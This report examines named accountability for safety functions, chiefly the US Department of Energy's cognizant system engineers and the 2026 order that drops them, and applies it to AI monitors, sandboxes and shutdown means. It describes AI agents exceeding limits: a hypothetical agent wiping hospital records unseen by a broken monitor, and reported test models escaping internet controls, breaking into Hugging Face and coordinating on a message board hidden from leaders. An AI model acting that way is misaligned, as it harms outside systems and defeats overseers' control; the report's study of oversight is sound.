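# Named accountability for the safety functions of AI systems

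## What it means to make one person answer for a safety function

Under named accountability for safety functions, an organisation identifies the equipment that stands between a hazard and the people it could hurt, and appoints one named person for each such system. That person must know whether the system works and must answer for its care. Nuclear sites have used this arrangement, and AI systems raise the same need. Suppose a company lets AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) run commands on its customers' servers. A monitor is meant to read each command and halt the agent before a harmful one runs. Three weeks ago a software update stopped the monitor from reading a tenth of the commands, and today an agent wiped a hospital's appointment records with a command the monitor never read. Whose job was it to know that the monitor had stopped working,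 and who could have stopped the agents until somebody fixed it?

The US Department of Energy used to require its nuclear sites to assign an engineer to each active safety system. It dropped the requirement from its orders for new reactors in 2025, as the NPR reporter Geoff Brumfiel found in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026), and then from its general order, *Facility Safety* (2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that models under test had got past the controls on their internet access and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

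### Function, subsystem and operability

A safety function is what a system must do to prevent or limit a specified harm. In a laboratory that handles plutonium powder, for example, fans must keep drawing smoke through filters after a fire so that the radioactive dust stays in the building. Filtering the air after a fire is the safety function, and the fans and filters are the means.

It helps to identify the safety function before the equipment that performs it. Under the Department of Energy's 2026 order, safety analysts must work out which functions would prevent or limit an accident, and identify the controls that will perform them. Someone who starts from the equipment list can easily end up with one person responsible for the fans, another for the filters, and nobody for keeping the air clean. An AI company can make the same mistake if one team looks after a classifier, another looks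 after the software that routes requests to it, and no one can say whether the company blocks dangerous requests.

Some safety functions matter more than others. The federal rule on nuclear safety management, in the copy FindLaw publishes, divides safety equipment into two groups. "Safety class" equipment is necessary to limit the public's exposure to radioactive material. "Safety significant" equipment makes a major contribution to worker safety or to defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that a single failure does not let the hazard out.

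A safety-critical subsystem is a part of a larger system that performs a safety function, so its failure could allow serious harm. It usually includes more than it first appears to. The Department of Energy's glossary entry *Structures, Systems, and Components (SSCs) that are part of the safety basis* includes the support systems that safety equipment needs to work. A fan needs electricity, so its electrical supply counts. The monitor in the opening example needs a complete feed of commands, permission to read them, and code that halts the agent based on the monitor's output. The update broke the feed without changing the monitor's own program.

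Operability is the present ability of a subsystem to perform its safety function to its stated criteria. The idea is well developed for commercial reactors in the United States. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary entry *Operable* defines a system as operable when it can perform its specified functions and the instruments, controls, power, cooling and other support it needs can also do their part. A system can be operable while switched off, as an emergency generator is if it would start on demand. It can also be running but inoperable, like a fan behind a torn filter. Similarly, a misuse classifier can return a score for every request and still be inoperable if nothing happens when the score is high.

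At a reactor, the consequences of finding equipment inoperable are also settled in advance, so an engineer who judges a pump inoperable does not have to persuade anyone that the finding matters. Each plant's licence documents set "limiting conditions for operation", the lowest level of equipment performance at which the plant may safely run. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Operability Guidance*, an operator that falls below such a limit must shut the reactor down or take the remedial action that those documents permit.

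Under the inspection procedure that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) issued in May, federal inspectors then review whether plants properly justified their findings of operability, so that "no unrecognized increase in risk has occurred". The word "unrecognized" matters because operators who know that a pump is out, and who follow the permitted remedy, are in a far better position than operators who wrongly believe that the pump works. The company with the half-blind monitor wrongly believed for three weeks that its monitor worked.

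### The written standard and the person who holds it

Nobody can judge whether a subsystem meets its criteria unless someone has written them down. At a Department of Energy nuclear facility, the criteria follow from the safety basis, which is the approved analysis of the facility's hazards and of the controls that keep it safe. The federal rule, again in FindLaw's copy, requires "reasonable assurance" that the facility can operate safely, which is much less than proof. Its definition of controls includes management programmes and other measures as well as hardware, so a safety basis can depend partly on people following procedures.

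The same rule requires the contractor to get the department's approval before any change that could make an analysed accident more likely or more severe, or create a kind of accident that the analysis never considered. The reason is that an assurance of safety covers the facility as the analysts described it and does not automatically extend to a different one. The same reasoning applies fairly well to AI. If a company uses an old monitor on a more capable model, the earlier judgement that the monitor was good enough is no longer well supported, even though the monitor itself has not changed.

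A named owner is the one person an organisation appoints to know a subsystem's condition and to answer for the oversight of its safety function. Brumfiel describes the nuclear version, in which each part of a reactor whose failure could lead to a severe accident has one person responsible for understanding it. The Department of Energy's *Facility Safety* (2012), which the 2026 order replaced, describes the role more fully and calls this person the "cognizant system engineer", meaning the engineer who knows the system.

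The duties in that order are mostly to know the system's condition and act on that knowledge. The engineer had to follow the system's operating status and maintenance history, spot trends, start corrective action when something went wrong, and give "assistance in determining operability". This meant giving technical support to line management, the managers who run the facility. The order did not put the engineer in charge of running it, so a named owner in this sense is not a lone guardian who controls the off switch.

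### Four meanings of "responsible"

Most talk of accountability confuses different meanings of "responsible". The word can mean that a person does a task, has the authority to decide, must explain the result, or is legally liable. In a small workshop, one person often has all four responsibilities, but a large organisation usually divides them among different people.

A technician who replaces a clogged filter is responsible for doing that task correctly. Her part ends once she has fitted the filter and signed the work record. Nobody expects her to know how the fans have performed over the past year.

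**Having authority to decide.** When a fan fails, the shift manager can order everyone to stop handling plutonium, even if he has no idea how to change a filter. He also has a duty to weigh stopping the work against whatever that will delay.

**Having to explain the result** is the meaning of accountability closest to named ownership. If a reviewer notices that airflow has been falling for six months and asks why, the engineer assigned to the ventilation system must be able to say what she saw, what she thought it meant, and whom she told. Most of the benefit comes before any review, because an engineer who expects the question has a reason to check the airflow figures in the first month.

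Answering for a safety function can mean **being legally liable** for it. The Department of Energy's 2012 order makes the main contractor responsible for meeting the requirements "regardless of the performer of the work". If a subcontractor fits the wrong type of filter, the main contractor is in breach, even if none of its own staff touched the filter. That duty falls on a company, and whether an individual could also be sued or prosecuted depends on other law. The order's chapter on system engineers lists their functions and qualifications but attaches no personal penalty to the job.

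Because these meanings differ, the opening question is two questions. Appointing an owner answers "Whose job was it to know?", since the owner is the person who must explain. It answers "Who could have stopped the agents?" only if the owner also has the authority to stop the work. An owner without that authority needs a manager within reach who has it, and a rule, like the reactor operator's, about what happens when someone says "it isn't working".

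A working monitor is not enough either. OpenAI's technical report on its July incident records that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, and that on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test run. OpenAI also wrote that an internal team had seen some of the troubling behaviour in late May, but that the leaders who handled the response in early July did not know about the improvised message board the agents were using to communicate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on warning signs. That seems fair, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. We can only guess whether a named owner would have given different advice in June, but the sequence shows that some people in a company can know about a problem for weeks before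 those with the authority to act on it do.

Mismatches between the four meanings cause predictable problems. A manager who has authority but lacks knowledge will let the work continue because he sees no reason to stop it. An engineer who must explain, but can't stop the work or reach someone who can, will end up explaining other people's decisions. A company that is liable may pay for a failure that none of its employees had a reason to prevent. Putting a name on a chart doesn't solve these problems by itself, and the organization also has to state which kinds of responsibility the person is taking on.

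### AI as the safeguard, and safeguards against AI

AI can be involved in a safety function in two different ways. In the first, a learned subsystem, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than part-by-part design, performs a safety function in a machine or plant. The standard example is obstacle detection in a vehicle. The hazard is the moving vehicle, and the learned component must detect a pedestrian in time for the brakes to work. We call such a subsystem a *machine safeguard*.

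In other cases the hazard is an AI model. The model might help someone build a weapon, or an agent running on it might take a destructive action that nobody asked for. The safety function is to prevent or limit that, and subsystems that do this are called *model safeguards*. The repairs OpenAI announced after its incident included several: more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access, further controls on access to model weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model), and more computing power for monitors that read a model's written reasoning as it works.

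Some model safeguards are themselves learned and others are ordinary software, as the table shows. Individual products vary.

| Subsystem | Kind | Safety function | Usual construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detection in a vehicle | Machine safeguard | Notice a person or object in the path in time to brake | Learned |
| Misuse classifier | Model safeguard | Recognise a dangerous request or answer and block it | Learned |
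| Activity monitor | Model safeguard | Notice a harmful action by an agent and raise an alarm or halt it | Learned, ordinary software or a mixture |
| Isolated test environment ("sandbox") | Model safeguard | Keep a model under test away from outside systems | Ordinary software |
| Access controls | Model safeguard | Keep people and models away from networks, passwords and weights they have no permission to use | Ordinary software |
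| Means of shutdown | Model safeguard | End a model's run promptly on command | Ordinary software |

The division is by function, so one product can contain both kinds. A driverless taxi has an obstacle detector, which protects pedestrians from the car. It may also have a remote stop command, which protects them from the driving model when the model behaves badly. Different people are probably expert in each, and a company that appointed a single owner for "AI safety in the taxi" would be asking that person to know machine vision and fleet communications equally well.

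The two kinds also fail differently. An AI agent that cannot finish its task may well search its sandbox for weaknesses, whereas a pedestrian does not search an obstacle detector for them. The incident led OpenAI to conclude that highly capable agents can now work around technical controls when proper safeguards are missing. A sandbox can therefore be inoperable even though no part has broken and nobody has changed its code. If the flaw was there from the beginning, the sandbox could never have held that model, and it looked sound only because earlier models had not found the way out. Whether a model safeguard is operable always depends on the model it is used against, so a finding from last spring about a weaker model may be worth very little by autumn.

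Developers also switch some model safeguards off on purpose. OpenAI runs its hardest cybersecurity tests without the classifiers that protect its public products, because a classifier that blocked the model's attempts would hide what the model can do. This is legitimate, but it means that safety during the test depends more on the sandbox's isolation. The sandbox's owner can judge whether that isolation is good enough only if someone has told them which other safeguards are off.

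## How US nuclear sites assigned an engineer to each safety system

A sandbox owner depends on colleagues to tell them that the classifiers are off, much as an engineer responsible for a ventilation system depends on a repair crew to tell them that somebody moved a valve. The US Department of Energy worked on the engineer's version of this problem for about twenty-five years, and federal inspectors visited to check how the engineers were doing.

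Private contractors run many of these sites for the government. The contractor employs the cognizant system engineer, and the department's own employees check the contractor's work, so two people with different employers are supposed to know each system.

### The complaint that started it

The idea came from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a federal body outside the Department of Energy that reviews safety at the department's weapons sites and makes recommendations, which the Energy Secretary may accept or reject. On 8 March 2000 the Board sent Secretary Bill Richardson its Recommendation 2000-2. The department's *Recommendation 2000-2, Configuration Management, Vital Safety Systems* (2000) contains the text and the department's reply. The recommendation was mostly about "confinement ventilation", the fans, ducts and filters that keep radioactive dust inside a building. Almost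 all of the more hazardous facilities relied on it as the main protection for the public and for workers nearby.

The Board's staff reviewed the July 1998 to December 1999 incident reports on these systems and found problems with testing, maintenance, replacement parts, record-keeping, training and how operators ran the equipment. The Board inferred from this variety that there was "no single entity assigned responsibility" for the configuration and working state of a ventilation system as a whole.

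That deduction is plausible, because a maintenance team that looks only at maintenance won't notice that poor records and poor training are also wearing out a fan. But the evidence could also be explained by old buildings and a lack of money. Many of the buildings were near the end of their planned lives. The department's own review of the incident data found that the main causes were faulty equipment or materials and poor management. It also found that scarce resources often led sites to work around problems and accept marginally operable systems instead of repairing or upgrading them. A system engineer can report worn-out equipment but can't fund its replacement. The department's plan nevertheless assumed that sites could phase in system engineers without additional resources if they did it properly.

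The Board asked for ventilation experts to survey the systems, find the causes of their poor record and estimate how long each would last with and without refurbishment. It also wanted every major safety system to have documents recording its key design features and limits, and a "system engineer" who knew the safety basis and led the system's configuration management. Configuration management means keeping a system's requirements, documents and actual state in agreement as the system changes. Each engineer would need a trained successor, and the Board wanted the post filled through design, construction, operation and decommissioning.

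Commercial reactor operators already had system engineers, as did a few of the department's own contractors, including the one at a waste-processing plant on the Savannah River site. The department looked for models and judged that the uranium enrichment plants at Paducah and Portsmouth had the most mature arrangements. Their operator had copied successful commercial programmes.

Its plan put the engineer outside the operations group but inside line management, to insulate her judgement from production pressure. An engineer who reports to the shift manager may find it hard to tell him that the fan his work depends on is unfit. One in a separate safety office could speak more freely but might hear about problems late. This compromise works only if the manager to whom the engineer and the shift manager both ultimately report cares about safety as well as output.

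In September 2000 the Board complained that progress was "unduly slow" and that the people leading the plan did not clearly understand the point of the recommendation, which was to assess whether vital safety systems were ready to work. Under the plan the department issued on 31 October, contractors would first judge each system's readiness from their own records, and then teams would examine the doubtful systems in detail.

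Almost seven more years passed before the Board closed the recommendation on 8 August 2007. The chronology in the Department of Energy's *Recommendation 2000-2, Configuration Management, Vital Safety Systems* lists dozens of letters from that time, including a Board letter of January 2003 about safety plans that the department had stopped funding and another of November 2004 about configuration management at the Livermore laboratory in California. In May 2006 the Energy Secretary, Bodman (2006), told the Board that the department had met every commitment and had made contractor engineers and federal oversight staff a lasting part of its system. The closure is fair evidence that the department did what it had promised, but much weaker evidence that ventilation systems failed less often. Bodman's letter gives no failure rates from before or after.

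### What the 2012 order asked of the engineer

The Department of Energy wrote the engineer's role into its general safety order, and the 2012 version, Order 420.1C, gave the role its own chapter. The chapter covered operating nuclear facilities in hazard categories 1, 2 and 3, where 1 is the most hazardous. It applied to active systems that the safety basis classed as safety class or safety significant, and to any other active systems that managers had designated as important to defence in depth. The Board had wanted an engineer assigned from the design stage onwards, but the order only encouraged managers to consider assigning one before a facility opened.

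An active system has to do something when needed, such as a fan turning or a detector tripping, while a passive system, such as a thick wall or a sealed vessel, only has to stay intact. The order left out passive systems and gave no reason. It probably did so because an active system can change from week to week and produces readings that someone can monitor, whereas a wall ages slowly and usually needs only occasional inspection. Few AI safeguards would count as passive by that reasoning. Even a sandbox would not, because a new model can be capable enough to escape a sandbox that held earlier ones.

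The order required at least one qualified engineer for each active system in the programme and a written rationale for the assignments. A large or very important system could have several engineers, and one engineer could look after several systems. This flexibility was part of the graded approach of matching the effort spent on a control to the hazard and to the importance of the system. For example, a facility being decommissioned might need more of an engineer's attention than one in normal operation, because crews keep modifying and removing equipment. It might need less once that work is over and the building only needs monitoring.

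The engineer had ten duties, four of which kept her informed about the system. For a set of exhaust fans in a plutonium laboratory, for example, she had to follow the fans' status, repair history and trends; keep track of modifications in progress; help operators review the key readings; and keep up with the manufacturer's advice and warnings and with experience elsewhere in the industry. If another site had found that the same type of bearing tends to crack after ten years, she was supposed to know that before it happened at her site.

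When something looked wrong, the engineer had to start corrective action, help managers determine operability, and provide or support the analysis whenever anyone suspected that the fans were degraded or inoperable. Helping to determine operability could include working out whether a strange reading came from a bad fan or a bad gauge.

The engineer's last three duties concerned change. She had to ensure that configuration management was effective. She also had to concur on design changes and on any decision to accept a part that departed from its specification, substitute an equivalent part, or approve an ordinary commercial part for safety use. Finally, she had to concur on the procedures for operating, maintaining and testing the system.

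To qualify, an engineer had to know the facility's safety basis, including her system's safety function, its performance criteria and the reason for its safety classification. She also had to know the relevant codes and standards, the rules on design, procurement and replacement, how the facility operated, and the manufacturer's manuals and warnings. Finally, she had to know the system's current condition. This last requirement tied the job to a particular person. A good ventilation engineer from another site could arrive with most of the other knowledge, but she could learn the present state of the site's fans only by spending time with them.

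### Who decides whether work continues

The engineer does not make the operating decision. The Department of Energy's 2000 plan made line management responsible for the facility's safety, and the 2012 order kept the engineer in a supporting role. Neither the plan nor the order's chapter on engineers specifies which post must make the decision, so each site has to state in its own procedures whether it falls to a shift manager, a facility manager or somebody else.

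In the fan example, an operator might notice that airflow is low. The engineer checks whether the reading is accurate, compares it with the performance criteria, and gives her opinion on whether the fans could still clear smoke after a fire. A manager then decides what to do, but only within limits that the facility's technical safety requirements have already set, much like the limits on a commercial reactor.

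The engineer had more authority over design changes than over failures. A design change needed her concurrence, which is close to a veto, but if a fan stopped, she could only advise. The order's chapter required each site to write down the engineers' authorities, but it does not specify what happens if an engineer refuses to concur or a manager rejects her view of operability. An owner with these powers over the monitor in this report's opening example could have held up the software update that blinded it, but she could not have stopped the agents herself.

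One sentence in the plan went further, making the system engineer responsible for "ensuring the assigned safety system(s) remains operable", which depends partly on budgets and repair crews she doesn't control. The 2012 order gave her the lesser responsibility of "maintaining overall cognizance" of the system. This is fairer to the engineer but also easier to satisfy on paper, since she can be well informed about a system that is slowly getting worse.

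### The second engineer, on the government's side

The Board had also asked the department to find out whether it employed enough people who understood these systems. Without such people, the government would have to take the contractor's word for the condition of its own facilities. The department's response led to the role of safety system oversight engineer, a federal employee who checks how well the contractor looks after assigned safety systems.

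Under the 2000 plan, the federal expertise each site needed depended on the systems there. If a local office could not practicably keep an expert on a particular system, it had to be able to call on one from elsewhere in the department. In 2003 the department twice sent the Board an updated list naming the people who held the role.

Under the plan, these federal experts were to oversee the contractor and also support it when a significant problem arose with a system. These jobs can conflict, because an expert who helped design a repair is not the ideal person to judge whether it was adequate. A site with several federal experts could assign a different one to each job, but not every site had several.

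The Department of Energy's 2012 order set out the corresponding duty in general terms. It required the heads of the department's field offices to oversee both the contractors' engineer programmes and the operability of the systems those programmes covered. A federal engineer therefore had to check equipment such as fans, as well as the paperwork on the contractor's engineer responsible for it.

### Hanford in 2002

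The early results were mixed. In October 2002, four members of the Board's staff and an outside expert spent three days at Hanford, a site in Washington State that produced plutonium for nuclear weapons and now has to deal with the waste. *Status of Recommendation 2000-2, Configuration Management, Vital Safety Systems, Hanford* (Burnfield, 2002) reports their findings.

Two of the contractors approached the task very differently. Fluor Hanford left each of its six projects to set up its own system engineer programme, and the quality varied widely. Some projects' qualification requirements lacked key elements, such as adequate knowledge of the system or of the safety basis. Data for tracking performance and reliability were available, but nobody formally analysed the trends. In one project, two vital safety systems had no engineer at all. CH2M Hill, which managed the tanks of radioactive waste,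 defined the role clearly, trained the engineers and their backups, and started quarterly reports on the condition of each system.

Even in the tank farms, assigning an engineer to a system did not guarantee that anyone was checking it. The Board's staff walked through one ventilation system whose engineer had held the post for about three years. Several pressure gauges had no calibration sticker or an expired one, and two control valves were past their calibration dates. Neither the engineer nor the facility manager knew the policy on calibrating them. The engineer was supposed to walk the system every week and record each walk, but the records had gaps.

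The federal side was weaker still. One of the department's two Hanford offices had assigned ten experts, mostly with strong technical backgrounds, but they had no site-specific qualification requirements or planned successors and spent little time in the field. The other office gave the role as a side duty to two people whose main job was watching day-to-day operations. Burnfield objected that the extra role would take them away from that job.

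A laboratory building at the site had the reverse problem. One building engineer looked after all its safety systems full time and spent four to six hours a week walking through them. He understood the safety basis and configuration management well, but the laboratory's rules didn't require that knowledge or the walks. The arrangement was working because of his own knowledge and effort, and his replacement could have met every written requirement while doing much less.

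The report contains some evidence that the engineers were worth having. A federal office assessed three vital safety systems in detail and had no significant findings about the condition of the equipment, while the contractor's new health reports recorded a number of equipment deficiencies. The report doesn't match the two sets of results system by system, so the comparison is loose. But the difference is what one would expect if people who see a system every week notice things that a visiting team misses.

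### Livermore and Los Alamos two decades later

By the 2020s the department had a separate office, the Office of Enterprise Assessments, that examined how well sites managed their safety systems. In two of its reports, on buildings that handle plutonium, the office checked the engineer programme against the 2012 order. Both times it found that the programme generally met the requirements, with some exceptions.

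The Department of Energy's *Independent Assessment of Safety System Management at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* (2025) examined three systems in Building 332 between October and December 2024: the final air filters, the controls on hydrogen gas, and the exhaust from the gloveboxes, which are sealed cabinets for handling plutonium. It listed thirteen weaknesses, but only one was a "finding", the more serious of its two grades. The finding concerned the care of measuring and test equipment. Five of the ten instruments the assessors checked were either badly stored or missing from the database that tracks calibration.

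The engineers the assessors interviewed knew their systems well, but there were too few of them. Most looked after more than one safety system, and none of the three systems had a qualified backup engineer. The engineer for the final filters had reached only the first level of qualification, and the job required the third, so managers provided oversight to compensate. The assessors called the shortage a vulnerability for both operations and maintenance. It also suggests that the assumption made in 2000, that the scheme would need no additional resources, was optimistic.

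Each year an engineer also had to assess the condition of the same filter system and write a report. The report for 2023, which the laboratory completed in April 2024, was identical to the previous year's and discussed only data from 2022, so it could not have alerted readers to a problem that arose in 2023. The assessors do not link this to the engineer's level of qualification, and there may be no link.

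Another weakness at Livermore shows how much depends on the written criteria. The filters have "demisters", which remove water droplets from the air so that the filters stay dry when nozzles spray water during a fire. The demisters need to remove 98.1 per cent of the water, but their design efficiency is 98 per cent. The contractor argued that they do better with the larger droplets that the nozzles produce. However, the yearly check was a visual inspection, in a spot that is hard to see into, to confirm that the demisters were intact and unplugged. Inspectors had often noted "layers of corrosion" without stating why it was acceptable. An engineer could therefore have confirmed every year that the demisters met their criterion without knowing whether they would work.

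The Department of Energy's *Independent Assessment of Safety System Management at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2026) describes a much better staffed programme. Between May and July 2025, assessors examined two systems at Plutonium Facility 4: the ventilation and the confinement system it works with, and a test rig that uses flammable gas. Every system in the building had a qualified engineer and several qualified backups. The engineers wrote quarterly health reports, discussed them at monthly meetings and walked through their systems. The federal oversight engineers walked through the systems twice a month and met the contractor's engineering groups monthly, whereas the experts at Hanford were seldom in the field.

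Los Alamos had the fuller engineer programme, but it had four findings to Livermore's one. That difference is not evidence that a fuller programme makes a site worse, because the two teams sampled different systems and neither report compares a building that has named engineers with one without them. The findings do show where a good programme can leave gaps.

Two of them concerned the analysis behind the safety controls. The analysts had assumed that an earthquake would start only one fire, though their own supporting calculation indicated that several were physically possible. They had also assumed that all the ventilation would be off afterwards. If the supply fans kept running while the exhaust fans were off, more contaminated air could escape than the analysis allowed for, and the confinement system might fail. That system is passive, so the 2012 order did not require an engineer for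 it, but whether it worked depended on what the fans did. The gap was in the safety basis itself, so a ventilation engineer could faithfully check her fans against the approved criteria and still miss the dangerous combination.

A third finding was that the contractor had not applied sound engineering principles to all its engineering documents. For example, it had set an alarm for low air pressure without allowing for the instrument's inaccuracy, and it had no calculation to show that a backup battery would still deliver enough voltage at the end of its life. The alarm error mattered little, because the equipment needed far less pressure than the requirement specified. The fourth finding, which may be the most worrying, concerned similar engineering errors that assessors had found in another system at the site in 2022. The contractor had graded that earlier finding "low", so nobody analysed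 its causes, and had then closed the corrective actions without dealing with the broader problem.

The health reports used colours to show the state of each system, but many showed green while listing several deficiencies. The contractor's process recommended yellow only for "significant" deficiencies and did not define "significant". A senior manager overseeing forty systems will look at the colours first, and could therefore miss a growing number of deficiencies in a system marked green.

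During one required test of a safety system at Los Alamos, operators had to troubleshoot and realign valves before the system passed on the third try, and they marked the test as satisfactory. Nobody formally investigated, so the laboratory never established why a valve was in the wrong position or how long the system had been impaired. Nobody entered the problem in the department's incident database either. An engineer who relied on the test record would have learned only that the system had passed. Engineers can look for trends only in what other people write down, so a site that wants them to notice problems has to make operators record failed attempts even when the system eventually passes.

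Department of Energy assessors found the local federal office overseeing Livermore well engaged and well aware of the facility's condition, but the office was twice late in approving the laboratory's maintenance programme. It was supposed to approve the programme at least every three years. The approval due in March 2020 came that September, and the next, due in September 2023, came that December.

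### The order without the engineer

On 5 August 2026 the department replaced the 2012 order with Order 420.1D. The chapter that covered the cognizant system engineer now covers only configuration management. The duties to keep documents current, control changes and assess systems remain, but the order no longer assigns them to the engineer, whose abbreviation appears only in the list of acronyms at the back.

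| Matter | Chapter V in 2012 | Chapter V in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Named engineer | At least one for each active system in the programme | None |
| Systems covered | Active safety class and safety significant systems, and others that managers designated for defence in depth | Systems that the safety basis relies on, with no exclusion for passive ones |
| Design documents | Sites must keep them current through formal change control | The same |
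| Reviews of operability | Periodic | Based on risk and performance, with exemptions from periodic review allowed |
| Tests after repair or modification | Required | Not mentioned |
| Ageing and obsolescence | A listed part of the programme | Not listed |

One improvement is that the new chapter does not exclude passive systems, so the documents for a confinement barrier now need the same care as those for the fans. But the chapter refers to systems that the safety basis relies on, so it may no longer cover the additional defence-in-depth systems that managers used to designate.

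The main loss is that the Department of Energy's new order does not assign the remaining tasks to a particular person. One department can keep the drawings current, another can control the repairs and a third can carry out the assessments, and all three can comply without anyone knowing the fans as a whole. The Board complained about nearly the same thing in 2000. Contractors can still appoint system engineers, and some probably will, since the practice came from industry. But a voluntary post is easier to leave vacant when qualified people are scarce, as they already were at Livermore when the post was compulsory.

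The new exemption from periodic reviews is also a concern, because a site can get one where performance indicators "demonstrate stable, low-risk conditions". The Los Alamos health reports show that a system's indicator can stay green while its deficiencies accumulate, and the Livermore filter report looked stable because it was the previous year's report. Such indicators are a reasonable basis for fewer reviews only if someone who knows the system checks that they reflect its condition, which was the engineer's job under the old order.

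The order gives no reason for removing the role, but it also loosens other requirements. For example, sites now have to review their assessments of earthquakes and other natural hazards every twenty years instead of every ten. The official who approves the safety basis must also decide on most exemption requests within fourteen days of a substantially complete request, whereas the old order advised allowing forty-five days just for the department's nuclear safety office to comment. These changes suggest that the aim was to reduce the burden of compliance generally, though this is an inference.

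On balance, the department's own inspections seem to support giving the engineers more help and better criteria, and they provide little support for doing without them. A defender of the change could still make a decent case from Los Alamos, where a full set of engineers and backups had not prevented the serious problems, which were in accident analysis, engineering calculations and the handling of past findings. Money spent on better analysis might have done more good. That case would be stronger if the new order had moved the effort there, but it keeps most of the old engineering requirements and removes only the assigned engineer. It is also hard to count the failures the engineers prevented, because an assessment does not record a bearing replaced in time as a success for the programme.

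The new order does not immediately remove any engineer from a post. If a contract already includes the cancelled order's requirements, they stay in force until the department and the contractor modify the contract. The contracts for Livermore and Los Alamos may include the 2012 requirements, as the assessments against that order suggest, and if they do, both laboratories must still have these engineers for now. The change will affect new contracts and new facilities first. In 2025 the department had already dropped the requirement for an engineer from its orders for the reactor projects whose rules Brumfiel examined.

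The future of the federal oversight engineer is less clear. The 2012 order required field offices to oversee the contractors' engineer programmes and the operability of the systems those programmes covered. The 2026 order requires only "an appropriate self-assessment and oversight program" for its requirements in general. The old instruction did not itself create a named federal post for each system, so removing it does not abolish one, and a field office could keep its oversight engineers under the general duty. Their work would change, though, because at Los Alamos they learned a good deal by talking to the contractor's system engineers, and a contractor may not have any under a new contract.

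## Accountable people in aviation, finance, health care and other industries

The cognizant system engineer knew one safety system in detail and advised the managers who ran the facility. Other industries also make named individuals accountable for safety, but they often choose the person who runs the equipment or controls the budget. Naming someone means something different in each of the five US and UK regimes described here.

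### Five regimes

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires someone with a senior operator licence to be in the control room whenever a commercial reactor is operating. This named person directs the operators who work the controls and is responsible for the whole reactor until the next shift takes over. If she thinks the reactor is in danger, she can have it shut down without asking a manager. To earn the licence, she has to pass a written examination and a practical test. Afterwards she takes a practical test every year and a written examination at least every two years, and she has to work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep the licence active.

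At American airlines, the person accountable for safety is an executive who works far from the machinery. Part 5 of the Federal Aviation Administration's regulations requires an airline to have a safety management system, which is an organised way of finding hazards, controlling them and checking that the controls work. The airline must also identify an accountable executive, who has final authority over its operations, controls the money and staff they need, and is ultimately responsible for their safety performance. The executive signs the safety policy, must act when safety performance is poor, and appoints other managers to look for hazards and monitor the controls. Part 5 does not require the executive to pass an examination.

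The United Kingdom's armed forces have "duty holders", commanders answerable for the risk that military flying will kill someone. The *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) recommended a new structure after the loss of a patrol aircraft and its crew, and the government then created these posts. Duty holders sit at three levels, typically from a station commander up to the head of the service. A duty holder who cannot reduce a risk to a tolerable level must restrict or stop the flying, or refer the decision upwards.

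British banks and insurers must name senior managers under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. Parliament introduced the regime after a parliamentary commission complained that bankers had escaped blame for the financial crisis by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) explains that each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and each firm keeps a map of who holds which. The Authority supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, while the Financial Conduct Authority supervises how firms treat customers and markets. One or both must approve senior managers as "fit and proper" before they start the job. The firm itself certifies a much larger group of staff each year.

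In England, two national standards require a clinical safety officer for health software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals and clinics that use the software. The officer must be an experienced clinician with current professional registration and knowledge of risk management. For software that calculates drug doses, for example, the manufacturer's officer makes sure that somebody has worked out how it could harm a patient, and approves the safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the product is safe enough to use. The hospital's officer does the same for the way the hospital will use it.

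| Named person | What they own | Test of competence | Power to stop operations | Personal sanction | Who checks them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior reactor operator (US) | One reactor, for one shift | Repeated written and practical examinations | Yes, immediately | Loss of licence; prosecution for wilful violations | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Accountable executive (US airlines) | Safety of the whole operation | None set, but must control money and staff | Yes | None specific to the post; the regulator acts mainly against the airline | Federal Aviation Administration |
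| Duty holder (UK military aviation) | Risk to life from flying under their command | Selection and training by the services | Yes | Military discipline, or prosecution under general law | Military Aviation Authority |
| Senior manager (UK finance) | An area of the business | Firm and regulator judge whether the person is fit and proper | Depends on the post | Fine or ban | The two financial regulators |
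| Clinical safety officer (England) | Clinical risk of a product or its use | Clinical registration and knowledge of risk management | Not by right, but can withhold approval of the safety case | Action by the professional regulator | Mainly the employer; the hospital also checks that the manufacturer followed its standard |

### Who knows and who can stop

None of these people is responsible for just one safety function. The senior operator comes closest to knowing the equipment's present condition, but she has a whole reactor to watch and hands over to someone else at the end of her shift. The airline executive could ground every aircraft, but will probably hear about a cracked part only if somebody reports it. An AI company that copied the airline rule could likewise have someone who can stop its agents but doesn't know that a monitor has failed. The system engineer had the opposite problem,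 so the two roles can complement each other.

The tests of competence also measure different things. A reactor operator must show that she can operate her particular reactor. Professional registration is good evidence that a clinical safety officer is a competent doctor or nurse, but weak evidence that she understands how software fails. Part 5 mostly tests whether the executive has power. That suits someone who mainly funds repairs and settles arguments between departments, but it would be a poor test for someone who has to decide whether an alarm is false.

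Independent checking looks weakest for the manufacturer's clinical safety officer, whose employer may also want the product on sale by a certain date. The hospital's officer partly corrects this by reviewing the manufacturer's work as a buyer, much as the federal oversight engineer reviewed the contractor's, but a hospital that buys dozens of products may not have time to review them thoroughly.

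### How responsibility for the Nimrod became diffuse

RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all fourteen people on board died. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230* reprints the review's account of the loss. The aircraft had just refuelled in flight, and the review concluded that escaped fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe. Designers had placed the pipe near the fuel system decades earlier.

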